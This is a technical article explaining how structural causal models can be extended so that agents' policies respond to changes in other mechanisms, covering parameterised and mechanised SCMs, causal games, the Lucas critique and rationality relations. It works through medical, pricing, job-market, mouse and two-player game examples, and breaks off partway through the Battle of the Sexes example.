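# Causal models whose mechanisms depend on agents' policies

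## Causal models, games and the problem of an agent who adapts

A causal model describes mathematically how some quantities determine others, so that its user can work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. A game-theoretic model describes agents who choose what to do by considering their own payoffs and each other's choices. The models covered here combine the two. Some of their causal relationships are agents' policies, which the agents revise when they learn that their circumstances have changed.

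Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) describe the combination of causal models and games at length in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, and call the resulting models causal games. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a closely related framework in *Discovering Agents* to identify which parts of a system are agents. Both frameworks build on the older structural causal model and influence diagram.

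### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, a directed graph over them, one function for each variable, and a probability distribution over random noise. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent, that is a direct cause, of the second. Each function takes the values of a variable's parents, together with a noise term that belongs to that variable alone, and returns the variable's value:

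$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, E_V)$$

All the randomness is in the noise terms $E_V$, and their values determine every other variable. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) adopts a version in which the noise terms are independent of one another and the graph has no cycles, so one can compute the variables in order, causes first. The Oxford lecture notes *Structural causal models* exclude cycles because the equations may then have no unique solution.

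A variable's function and noise together make up its mechanism. Averaging over the noise turns the mechanism into a conditional distribution, written $\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}_V)$, which gives the probability of each value of $V$ for each combination of values of its parents. Multiplying these distributions together for all the variables gives the probability of each complete outcome.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of a causal model. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension, a symptom, appears in 95% of resistant patients and in no others. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30%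 of the others survive. The causal graph therefore has arrows from resistance to hypertension, from hypertension to the drug, and from both resistance and the drug to survival.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a model into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what seeing one thing suggests about another. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it, so the drug looks very effective.

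The second level is intervention. The operation $do(X = x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. The arrows into $X$ disappear because nothing in the model influences $X$ now. If everybody gets the drug, 25% survive, compared with 40% if nobody gets it, so the drug does harm on average. It looked good because doctors gave it mostly to people with the symptom, who are all resistant and would mostly have lived anyway.

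Counterfactuals occupy the third level. An example is whether the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction updates the distribution of the noise given what happened to these patients. Action replaces the drug function with "yes". Prediction computes survival in the altered model with the updated noise. About 2% of these patients would have lived, which is the share of resistant people among the untreated dead. No trial could measure this, because nobody can run the treatment again on the same patients.

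A complete SCM determines the answers to questions at all three levels, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels.

Setting a variable to a constant is usually called a hard intervention. A soft intervention gives the variable a different function or conditional distribution, and may also change its parents. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) allows both kinds of replacement, provided that the new graph still has no cycles. In the medical example, a health authority might order doctors to prescribe the drug to exactly those patients who show the symptom. This is a soft intervention because it changes the rule by which treatment depends on the symptom, rather than setting any patient's treatment directly. In the model, the order raises overall survival from 44% to 47%,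 which is better than treating everybody or nobody.

### Influence diagrams and games

Somebody chooses a prescribing rule, but an SCM has no place to record this. An SCM represents the doctors' habits as one more function, just as it represents the biology of the disease. Influence diagrams, which come from decision analysis, mark the difference by dividing the variables into chance variables, decisions and utilities. A utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is for an agent. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when choosing.

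Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the idea to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities (journal version, Koller and Milch 2003). Their motive was computational. Suppose landowners along a new road each decide what to build after seeing only what stands immediately to the north. A game tree, the traditional way to represent this, grows exponentially with the number of owners, while the diagram grows linearly.

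Arrows between non-decision variables in these diagrams need only encode statistical dependence, although they look causal. Hammond and colleagues add, among other things, a causal reading of every arrow. More important here, a decision variable has parents and a list of possible actions, but no probability distribution until an agent chooses one.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker, whose temperament ($T$) is either hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university ($E$). A firm's automated system, which observes education but not temperament, then decides whether to offer a job ($J$). Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The graph is $T \to E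 \to J$, with further arrows from all three variables into the worker's payoff and from $T$ and $J$ into the firm's.

A decision rule gives the probability of each action for each observation the agent might make, for instance "offer the job to graduates, reject everybody else". An agent's policy is the collection of all its decision rules, so for an agent with a single decision the two coincide. As Koller and Milch point out, a decision rule has exactly the form of a conditional distribution. Put one in at every decision and the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic model. If $\pi$ stands for everybody's policies together, the probability of a complete outcome $v$ is

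$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V \notin D} \Pr(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \cdot \prod_{V \in D} \pi_V(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

where $D$ is the set of decisions, and $v_V$ and $\mathrm{pa}_V$ are the values that $V$ and its parents take in that outcome. The expected utility of an agent is the average of its total utility under this distribution. A decision rule is a best response if no other rule would give the agent a higher expected utility while everything else in the model, including the other agents' rules, stays fixed. When no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

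Suppose half the workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm offers everybody the job. The firm gains 0.5 on average, whereas it would lose 0.5 by refusing everybody, and a worker who went to university would only be worse off. In another equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Even a lazy worker then has a net gain of 3, compared with nothing if they didn't go. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium will occur.

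Even before anybody has chosen a policy, the graph shows which variables can carry information about which others. The criterion is d-separation, which concerns the routes between two variables along the arrows, in either direction, when the values of some other variables are known. Most variables along a route block it only if their values are known. A collider, where two arrows of the route meet head to head, blocks the route unless its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. If every route is blocked, the known variables d-separate the two variables, which are then independent given the known values, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

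In the job market, education d-separates temperament from the job offer. The route $T \to E \to J$ is blocked because education is known, and every other route is blocked at a payoff, where two arrows meet. Among applicants with the same education, the firm's decision is therefore independent of temperament. Suppose an auditor then learns that the firm lost money on one of these applicants. This information is downstream of the firm's payoff, so it opens a route between temperament and the offer. The applicant must be lazy if the firm made an offer and hard-working if it did not.

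### An agent who hears about the change

So far the two tools fit together well. If we choose policies, put them into the diagram, and write each conditional distribution as a function with noise, we get an SCM that we can use to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels. The difficulty comes when somebody changes a function that isn't a policy.

A firm sells a product that costs nothing to make. Expected sales are $100 - bP$, where $P$ is the price and $b$ measures how sensitive customers are to it. With $b = 1$, the best price is 50, which brings in 2,500. A modeller who watches this firm will write down an SCM with two functions, one that sets the price at 50 and one for demand. A soft intervention on demand then makes customers less sensitive, lowering $b$ to 0.5. The SCM keeps the same price function, so it predicts a price of 50, sales of 75 and revenue of 3,750. But a firm that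 knows about the change will charge 100, sell 50 and take in 5,000.

The price function changed although nobody intervened on it, which causal modelling normally rules out. In their definition of an SCM, Bareinboim and colleagues state the usual assumption that mechanisms stay the same unless somebody explicitly intervenes on them. That is reasonable for the biology of a disease. It is also reasonable for Kenton and colleagues' example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock will not grow if somebody fits a wider pipe. The assumption fails for the firm, and Kenton and colleagues take that contrast as the mark of an agent.

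SCMs can represent people's reactions to the value of a variable. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives "What will happen if we double the price?" as a typical question of the second level. The answer depends on how customers respond to the price they see, and the demand function already contains that response because price is one of its inputs. The firm, however, is reacting to a change in the demand function itself, and $b$ is not the value of any variable in the model.

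Replacing both functions at once would give the right numbers, but the modeller would have to work out the new price of 100 outside the model, which would then predict nothing about the firm. A better repair is to make $b$ a variable that influences how the firm sets its price. This takes some care, because $b$ describes a standing relationship between price and sales rather than an event in any one day's trading.

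The SCM's figure of 3,750 is correct if the firm learns of the change only after fixing its price. The question "what happens if demand changes?" therefore has two right answers, depending on whether the change comes before or after the agent settles on a policy.

With several agents, the effects spread further. In the job market, suppose the share of hard workers falls from a half to a quarter while nobody goes to university. Offering everybody the job now gives the firm an average payoff of −0.75, and refusing everybody gives it −0.25, so a firm that knows the new share stops hiring. The firm's best choice changes at a share of one third. If everybody had been going to university in order to get hired, and the firm stopped hiring graduates, the workers would have no reason to go, so their rule would change as well.

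Economists met this problem decades ago. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), took aim at the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ contains policy variables such as tax rates, $e$ is random shocks, and $\theta$ is a list of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, forecasters put in new values of $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decision rules of households and firms, which were best for the policies in force when the data came in. Change the policy and the rules change, and $\theta$ with them. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

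Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows roughly how large the error can be. A study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had in effect treated every credit as permanent. Lucas worked out what firms would do if they knew that the credit came and went. Using the study's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, he found that a credit that came often but never lasted would raise the capital stock firms want about seven times as much as a permanent one, because firms would hurry to invest while they could. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These rough figures assume that firms adjust their capital within a year, and Lucas expected the second ratio to be somewhat smaller under more realistic delays.

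Lucas accepted the same models for short-term forecasting, and he said that little in his argument was new, tracing it to Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman. He proposed treating a policy as a rule with parameters $\lambda$ and writing the behavioural parameters as a function of them, $\theta(\lambda)$, which economists would then estimate. He thought this feasible only where people understand the rule they live under. If a government changes course without announcing it, people find out gradually and in no systematic way, and he saw no way to predict how $\theta$ would change.

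## Indexing each function by a parameter

In the pricing example, customers' sensitivity $b$ was a fixed number in the demand function. To allow other values, a modeller can list every function each variable might have and label each one. Jørgensen and colleagues call the labels parameters and the resulting model a parameterised SCM.

### The definition

A parameterised SCM consists of

$$\big((\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{E}),\; G,\; \{\Theta_V\},\; \{F_V^{\theta}\},\; \Pr(\mathbf{E})\big)$$

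The variables $\mathbf{V}$, their noise terms $\mathbf{E}$, the acyclic graph $G$ and the noise distribution $\Pr(\mathbf{E})$ are the same as in an ordinary SCM. But each variable $V$ has a parameter space $\Theta_V$, and a function $F_V^{\theta}$ for each parameter $\theta$ in $\Theta_V$ instead of a single function. Each $F_V^{\theta}$ computes $V$ from its parents and its noise term.

Choosing one parameter for each variable gives every variable a single function, so the model becomes an ordinary SCM. Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals then work as before. A parameterised SCM is therefore a family of SCMs that share their variables, arrows and noise.

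For the firm, let sales be $100 - bP$, with parameter $b$, and let the parameter of the price be the amount $c$ that the firm charges. Setting $c = 50$ and $b = 1$ gives the original situation, $c = 50$ and $b = 0.5$ gives the SCM that made the wrong prediction, and $c = 100$ and $b = 0.5$ gives the SCM in which the firm has adapted. All three belong to the same family, as does an SCM in which the firm charges 3, because the parameters have no causes or probability distribution yet and any combination is allowed.

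The shared parts impose some limits. The graph must include an arrow from any parent that at least one function in the family uses, even if the other functions don't depend on it. The noise distribution is also fixed, so a modeller can make a variable more or less random only by changing its function, and this requires suitable noise. If a variable has two possible values, no parents, and a single fair coin toss as its noise, its functions can only give a value probability 0, ½ or 1. If the noise is instead a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the function "yes if the noise is at most $\theta$, otherwise no" gives "yes" with probability $\theta$, for any $\theta$ from 0 to 1.

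### Policies as parameters

In a parameterised SCM, every variable lacks a definite function until its parameter is set, whereas in an influence diagram only decisions start out without a distribution. A decision in a parameterised SCM is a variable whose parameter an agent chooses. That parameter is the decision rule, which is the agent's policy if the agent has only one decision.

Kenton and colleagues define a decision rule as a deterministic function of the agent's observations and a noise term, which lets the agent randomise. This function has the same form as any other in an SCM, so the definition needs no special case for policies.

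The policy of the doctors in the medical example consists of two numbers, the probability $s$ of prescribing when the symptom is present and the probability $t$ of prescribing when it is absent. Their habit was $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the health authority's order to treat exactly the patients with the symptom is $(1, 0)$. Treating everybody is $(1, 1)$ and treating nobody is $(0, 0)$. Working through the earlier figures for all values of $s$ and $t$ gives a survival rate of about

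$$0.40 + 0.071\,s - 0.221\,t$$

Survival rises with $s$ and falls with $t$, so the order gives higher survival than any other rule based on the symptom, including randomised rules. We could have found this by building a separate SCM for each rule, but there are infinitely many rules.

The definition does not distinguish the doctors' parameter from the parameters of the disease. They differ in where their values come from, which a parameterised SCM does not specify.

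### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues use an example with three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right ($D$). Its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$; otherwise it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is $D \to X \to U$.

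Let the mouse's policy be the probability $\pi$ that it chooses right, and let each noise term be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The functions can then be

$$F_D^{\pi}(E_D) = \begin{cases} \text{right} & \text{if } E_D \le \pi \\ \text{left} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$F_X^{p}(D, E_X) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } E_X \le p \\ \text{the opposite of } D & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

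$$F_U^{q}(X, E_U) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X = \text{right and } E_U \le q \\ 1 & \text{if } X = \text{left and } E_U > q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The noise term $E_U$ determines where the cheese is. The three parameters, $\pi$, $p$ and $q$, can each be any number from 0 to 1.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It may keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or slip and find it on the left. Its expected utility is

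$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

For a mouse that chooses left, the expected utility is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

Three quarters of that 0.30 comes from slipping: the mouse tries to go the wrong way and lands on the cheese.

For any values of the parameters, the expected utility works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\pi - 1)(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

Right is the better choice when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half, and also when both are below it, since a mouse that usually slips should aim away from the cheese. If either equals one half, the choice makes no difference. The formula covers every SCM in the family, but working out which $\pi$ the mouse will have requires an assumption about how the mouse chooses.

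Within any one of these SCMs, interventions work as usual. For example, the intervention $do(X = \text{right})$ corresponds to somebody lifting the mouse into the right-hand square. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability $q = 0.9$, regardless of its policy or the ice.

### Functions or whole distributions

Hammond and colleagues instead define a variable's parameter as its entire conditional distribution given its parents. The parameter space contains every such distribution the variable could have, so a decision's parameter space contains every possible decision rule.

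The mouse's choice has no parents, so a single number still specifies its distribution. The mouse's position now requires two numbers, the probability of ending up on the right after choosing right and the probability of ending up there after choosing left. The utility also requires two, one for each square. The model therefore has five free numbers instead of three.

The extra numbers allow situations that $p$ and $q$ cannot describe. Suppose only the right side is icy, so a mouse going right slips 40% of the time and a mouse going left never does. No value of $p$ gives this, because the function $F_X^p$ makes both directions equally slippery. No value of $q$ describes a world with no cheese, or with cheese in both squares. Choosing a family of functions rules out every function outside it, and if the true function is outside the family, even the best parameter value will give some wrong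 answers.

For decisions, the family limits what the agent can do. If the only permitted values of $\pi$ are 0 and 1, the mouse cannot randomise. This does not disadvantage a lone mouse, which can always do as well with a definite choice, but it would disadvantage a poker player who has to bluff unpredictably.

In return, a small family makes larger models manageable. Hammond and colleagues assume by default that each variable has finitely many values, so a conditional distribution is a finite table. If a firm can charge any price, the model would need a separate distribution of sales for every price. With the family $100 - bP$, it needs only the number $b$, which an economist can estimate from a few prices and use to predict sales at untried ones. Those predictions depend on the assumption that demand is linear in price.

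The family also contains information that a conditional distribution leaves out. In the functions above, a single noise term determines whether the mouse slips, whichever way it goes. We could instead give each direction its own patch of ice and its own random number, with the same probability of slipping. The conditional distribution and every expected utility would stay the same. But a mouse that slipped going right would also have slipped going left in the first version, whereas in the second it might not have. Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions typically produce the same distribution over a decision, unless the modeller restricts them to some parametric class. Jørgensen and colleagues build that restriction into the definition, partly because it suits AI agents whose policies are neural networks.

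Some statisticians would rather do without this additional information. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object to the usual assumption that the noise terms of an SCM are independent. They argue that it is untestable and unnecessary for most purposes, and that it lets researchers draw conclusions that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish. Jørgensen and colleagues include this assumption in their definition. If someone wants only expected utilities and the effects of interventions, I think the objection is fair against a detailed account of the noise, but not against a family of distributions with few parameters.

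A modeller can use functions without losing generality. If each variable has finitely many values and its noise is uniform, the parameter space can contain every conditional distribution, with one function chosen to produce each distribution. A parameterised SCM then covers all the distributions that Hammond and colleagues allow.

Two different parameters may stand for the same behaviour. If the modeller had described the mouse's policy by two numbers and used only their product as the probability of going right, $(0.5, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.5)$ would be different parameters but the same policy. When Jørgensen and colleagues later ask whether an agent's behaviour varies with its circumstances, they compare conditional distributions rather than parameters, which avoids mistaking a change in parameters alone for a change in behaviour.

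### Parameter nodes and regime indicators

*Influence diagrams for causal modelling and inference* (Dawid, 2002) put variables' mechanisms into the graph before either definition appeared. It added a node for the parameter of each variable, with an arrow from the parameter to the variable. A soft intervention on the variable becomes an ordinary intervention that sets its parameter node to a new value. However, Jørgensen and colleagues note that Dawid's parameter nodes have no parents. In the pricing example, there would be nodes for $b$ and the firm's pricing rule but no arrow between them, so a change in $b$ could not change the rule.

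Dawid also saw little need for noise terms. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, quote his view that there is "absolutely no good reason" to include extra variables that are purely mathematical fictions. His approach works with distributions instead. Richardson and Robins explain that it uses non-random regime indicators, with a different distribution for each value. For example, one value can correspond to the distribution for patients whom doctors treat as usual, and another to the distribution for patients who all receive the drug. The causal assumptions are statements that some part of the distribution is the same in both regimes.

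In the medical example, 74% of patients who take the drug survive under the doctors' usual habits, but only 25% do when everybody takes it. Once we also know whether a patient has natural resistance, survival given treatment no longer depends on the regime, because resistance alone determines whether a treated patient survives. Treatment and resistance together d-separate survival from the regime indicator. After surveying the various causal readings of a graph in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) still considered graphs with such indicators the cleanest.

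*A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) uses regime indicators in SCMs. The indicator $\sigma_X$ is idle when $X$ keeps its original function. Otherwise it specifies a replacement, which may be a constant, a deterministic rule based on other variables, or a random rule. In one example, students decide whether to have after-hours tutoring, depending on their motivation. A school is considering making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and unavailable to everyone else. This rule would remove the arrow from motivation to tutoring and add one from previous grades.

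A parameterised SCM has a single graph, so it would need both arrows from the start, with one function that doesn't depend on grades and another that doesn't depend on motivation. Regime indicators are more flexible here because the modeller doesn't have to foresee every input a future rule might use.

Correa and Bareinboim prove three rules for working out when data from one regime are enough to calculate what would happen in another. Another of their examples is a policy that cuts smoking by 90% among people under 21, which is more realistic than the usual $do(X = 0)$, under which nobody smokes. The rules apply to this policy too.

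But the value of an indicator comes from outside the model, and every function without an active indicator stays the same by definition. If students who want tutoring let their grades slip in response to the school's new rule, the rule has changed how grades are determined. The modeller could add an indicator for grades too, but would have to work out its value separately, as with the price of 100 in the pricing example.

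### Settable systems

White and Chalak, both economists, came closer to representing adaptation. They wanted a causal model that could include optimisation, equilibrium and learning. In their settable systems, each variable has two roles, a response (the value it takes when free to react to the rest of the system) and a setting (a value someone assigns to it).

Their main example is a forecaster who predicts $Y$ from $X$ with the formula $\alpha + \beta X$, and who chooses the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the average squared error as small as possible. If somebody fixes $\beta$, the best response for the other coefficient is

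$$\alpha = \mu_Y - \beta\mu_X$$

where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the averages of $X$ and $Y$. Suppose $\mu_X = 1$ and $\mu_Y = 2$, and that $X$ and $Y$ vary together in such a way that the best pair is $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. If somebody sets $\beta$ to 0, $\alpha$ moves to 2. If $\mu_Y$ rises to 3 while $\beta$ stays at 1, $\alpha$ also moves to 2. This is the sort of adjustment that Lucas asked for, with the coefficients of a person's rule as functions of the environment.

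A similar equation gives the best $\beta$ for a given $\alpha$. Pearl's causal model, as White and Chalak describe it, requires such a pair of equations to have exactly one solution. Here they sometimes have infinitely many. For example, if $X$ always equals 1, any two coefficients that add up to $\mu_Y$ forecast equally well. This is not a problem in a settable system, because each equation separately describes how one coefficient responds to a setting of the other. The modeller specifies which variables respond individually and which respond jointly, and each arrangement has its own response functions.

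All the variables in this example describe lasting features of the situation, namely the coefficients of a rule and the averages of a distribution. The example therefore includes the parameters and the causal relations between them, but it doesn't model a single day's events, such as an individual forecast. A parameterised SCM models such events but leaves out the causal relations between the parameters.

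Settable systems also require more detail about how agents choose. When several answers are equally good, the modeller adds a principle that selects one, so that the response function has a definite value. For a constant $X$, White and Chalak select $\beta = 0$ because it is the simplest. Such a selection is harder to justify in games. In their example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other opera. Going together to either event is an equilibrium, and neither stands out. Each person's response to the other is clear, but a joint response requires a convention for choosing between the two outings.

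Hammond and colleagues see this as the main difference from their own approach. Settable systems specify how agents choose actions or arrive at one equilibrium among many. Causal games can leave this unspecified and give an answer for each equilibrium. That seems preferable for the job market, where the payoffs don't determine whether workers go to university. The case for specifying the procedure is stronger when the modeller knows it, for instance because it is a learning algorithm with known code.

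### Structural causal decision processes

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), a related paper from computational economics, begins with a single-agent model whose variables are states, decisions and utilities. Some states are roots, which have neither a function nor a distribution. Once we supply values for the roots and a decision rule for each decision, the model becomes an ordinary SCM.

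Their standard example is a consumer who lives for two periods. The consumer starts with some money, receives an income, and spends part of the total. The rest earns interest and is available to spend in the second period. The initial money is a root.

All the functions in this model share one list of parameters, whereas in a parameterised SCM each variable has its own parameter space. The shared list does not include the decision rules. It is convenient when, for example, the same interest rate applies in twenty periods, because the modeller can change it in one place. Separate spaces make it easier to say which relationship has changed.

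Benthall and Lujan also let the parameters restrict what the agent may do. For example, a bank's credit limit could be a parameter, and lowering it would rule out some spending rules. In a parameterised SCM, the set of possible policies doesn't depend on the other parameters. A modeller could often work within this restriction by rewriting the policy, for example as the share of available money that the consumer spends, which is between 0 and 1 however much money there is.

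Because roots have no function, one model can supply the values for another's roots, so we can split a long problem into a chain of shorter ones. Under a d-separation condition, the best policy for the later part does not depend on the policy for the earlier part, so we can solve the later part first. Suppose each part has 1,000 possible policies and the variables that connect them together have 10 possible values. Checking every combination of policies would take a million evaluations. Solving the later part for each of the 10 values takes 10,000 evaluations, and then solving the earlier part takes 1,000, for a total of 11,000.

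The connecting variables have to carry everything from the first part that matters in the second. For the ordinary consumer, savings are enough. If the consumer gets used to a standard of living, so that high spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later, the connecting variables have to include past spending as well.

A structural causal decision process repeats such a model each period, with a variable that determines how much the agent discounts the future. The causal model can include how the agent forms memories, so it can describe an agent for whom remembering takes resources. The usual models of decisions under partial information instead assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally.

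Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents to future work. Their single agent finds its policy by maximising expected utility over all permitted decision rules. The maximisation happens outside the graph, as in an influence diagram. If the interest rate changes, the economist solves the problem again and puts the new policy into the model.

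## How the policies themselves are determined

A parameterised SCM can combine any price with any demand curve, and any choice by the mouse with any ice conditions. To predict what a firm will charge or which way a mouse will go, a modeller also needs to specify how the parameters get their values. Jørgensen and colleagues do this with a second causal model, whose variables are the parameters of the first.

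### Two layers

A mechanised SCM is a pair

$$(\tilde{M},\; M^{\Theta})$$

in which $M^{\Theta}$ is a parameterised SCM. Its variables are the object-level variables, which describe what happens in one run of the situation, such as an action or a payoff. For each object-level variable $V$, the other model $\tilde{M}$ has one mechanism variable $\tilde{V}$. The possible values of $\tilde{V}$ are the parameters in $\Theta_V$, so its value determines which function computes $V$. The model $\tilde{M}$ has no noise. It consists of one function for each mechanism variable, which takes the values of the other mechanism variables as its inputs.

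In the pricing example, the mechanism variables are the customers' sensitivity $\tilde{b}$ and the firm's pricing rule $\tilde{c}$. The sensitivity doesn't depend on anything else in the model, so its function is a constant. The firm's revenue is $c(100 - bc)$, which is highest at $c = 50/b$. The functions of $\tilde{M}$ are therefore

$$\tilde{b} = 1, \qquad \tilde{c} = 50/\tilde{b}$$

and the firm charges 50. If somebody changes $\tilde{b}$ to 0.5, the second equation gives a price of 100, which previously had to come from a calculation outside the model. Lucas wanted economists to estimate functions of this kind.

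Kenton and colleagues put both layers into one SCM with object-level variables and mechanism variables. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes. Hammond and colleagues start from an influence diagram, where the decisions and utilities are already labelled, and let only the decision rules depend on other mechanisms. In all three versions, the object-level graph has no cycles, but the mechanism graph may have them.

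### Solutions of a cyclic model

Cycles appear as soon as two agents take account of each other. If each agent's policy depends on the other's, neither comes first, so one cannot compute the values in order from cause to effect. Instead, one looks for values that satisfy all the equations at once. A solution of $\tilde{M}$ is a setting $x$ of all its variables such that

$$x_V = F_V(x_{-V}) \quad \text{for every variable } V$$

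where $x_{-V}$ is the setting of all the variables except $V$. Putting a solution into the parameterised SCM gives one ordinary SCM. If there are several solutions, the mechanised SCM describes a set of ordinary SCMs, and if there are none it makes no prediction.

The game of matching pennies can have no solution. Two players each put down a penny. The first wins if both pennies show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose that only pure strategies are available, meaning that each player's policy must be simply "heads" or "tails". The best policy for the first player is to copy the second, and the best policy for the second is to do the opposite of the first:

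$$\tilde{D}_1 = \tilde{D}_2, \qquad \tilde{D}_2 = \text{the opposite of } \tilde{D}_1$$

If both policies are "heads", the second equation fails. If the first is "heads" and the second is "tails", the first equation fails. The other two combinations fail in the same way.

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes this difficulty for cyclic models in general. Such a model may have no solution or several, and an intervention can create or remove solutions. In matching pennies, forcing the first player to choose heads changes the first equation to $\tilde{D}_1 = \text{heads}$, which creates one solution, where the first player chooses heads and the second chooses tails. If instead both players win when the pennies match, there are two solutions, both choosing heads and both choosing tails. Changing the second player's payoffs to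 reward a mismatch then removes both solutions. Bongers and colleagues therefore define a model by its equations alone and treat its solutions separately, so that an intervention is well defined even when it leaves the model without a solution. Jørgensen and colleagues do the same for $\tilde{M}$.

Policies can form a cycle without each one coming before the other in time. Bongers and colleagues mention that one can obtain a cyclic model from differential equations by considering only their equilibrium states. Kenton and colleagues interpret mechanism variables similarly. They imagine somebody repeatedly putting the mouse on the ice while it adapts its behaviour to what happened in earlier runs. Once it has finished learning, one can measure its decision rule by watching many more runs. With two learners, the equations describe a state in which each has settled on a policy that suits the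 other's. They don't describe how the learners get there or guarantee that they will.

### Rationality relations

The equation $\tilde{c} = 50/\tilde{b}$ came from the assumption that the firm maximises its revenue. A rationality relation expresses such an assumption in a general form. For each setting $\tilde{c}$ of all the other mechanisms, which Jørgensen and colleagues call a context, the relation gives the set of decision rules that the agent might adopt. This set must contain at least one rule in every context. Under the best-response relation, a rule $\tilde{s}$ is in the set exactly when it maximises expected utility:

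$$\tilde{s} \in R^{\mathrm{BR}}(\tilde{c}) \iff \tilde{s} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{s}'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}',\, \tilde{c}}\,[U]$$

The candidate rule $\tilde{s}'$ and the context $\tilde{c}$ together give every mechanism a value. The object-level model is then an ordinary SCM that gives a probability for each payoff, and these probabilities determine the expectation.

For the mouse, the context consists of the probability $p$ that it keeps its footing and the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right. The earlier formula for its expected utility gives the best response

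$$\pi = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (go right)} & \text{if } (2p-1)(2q-1) > 0 \\ 0 \text{ (go left)} & \text{if } (2p-1)(2q-1) < 0 \\ \text{any number from 0 to 1} & \text{if } (2p-1)(2q-1) = 0 \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, the product is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the mouse goes right. If somebody usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that $q = 0.1$, the product is $-0.4$ and the mouse goes left. It still gets the cheese 70% of the time, but would get it only 30% if it kept going right. This assumes the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could find out by trial and error if the new value of $q$ applied in every run.

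Hammond and colleagues mention that other relations suit other agents, such as those that settle for a policy within some margin of the best one because finding the best would take too much computation. The definition would even allow an agent that minimises its own expected utility, although they concede that it would be hard to call such an agent rational.

A rational outcome is a setting of all the policies that satisfies every rationality relation. Under best response, if each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. If an agent makes several decisions, a rational outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium, because best response applies to each decision rule separately, with the others held fixed. Suppose an agent controls two switches and receives a prize only if both are up. Leaving both down satisfies the relation for each switch, since moving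 one switch alone gains nothing. But it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the agent would do better by raising both.

Rational outcomes may also fail to exist when agents can randomise. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) studies agents who forget what they previously knew or did. If such agents randomise separately at each decision, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. Fox avoids this problem by letting an agent randomise once over complete plans, or by letting a shared random signal coordinate the agents.

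### Battle of the Sexes

Jørgensen and colleagues work through a version of the game that White and Chalak used, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Each person chooses opera or football without seeing what the other chooses. The payoffs, with the first player's given first, are:

| | Second player: opera | Second player: football |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
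| **First player: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The object-level variables are the two decisions, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the two payoffs, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The mechanism variables $\tilde{D}_1$ and $\tilde{D}_2$ are the probabilities with which the players choose opera. Each decision's function has the same form as the mouse's.

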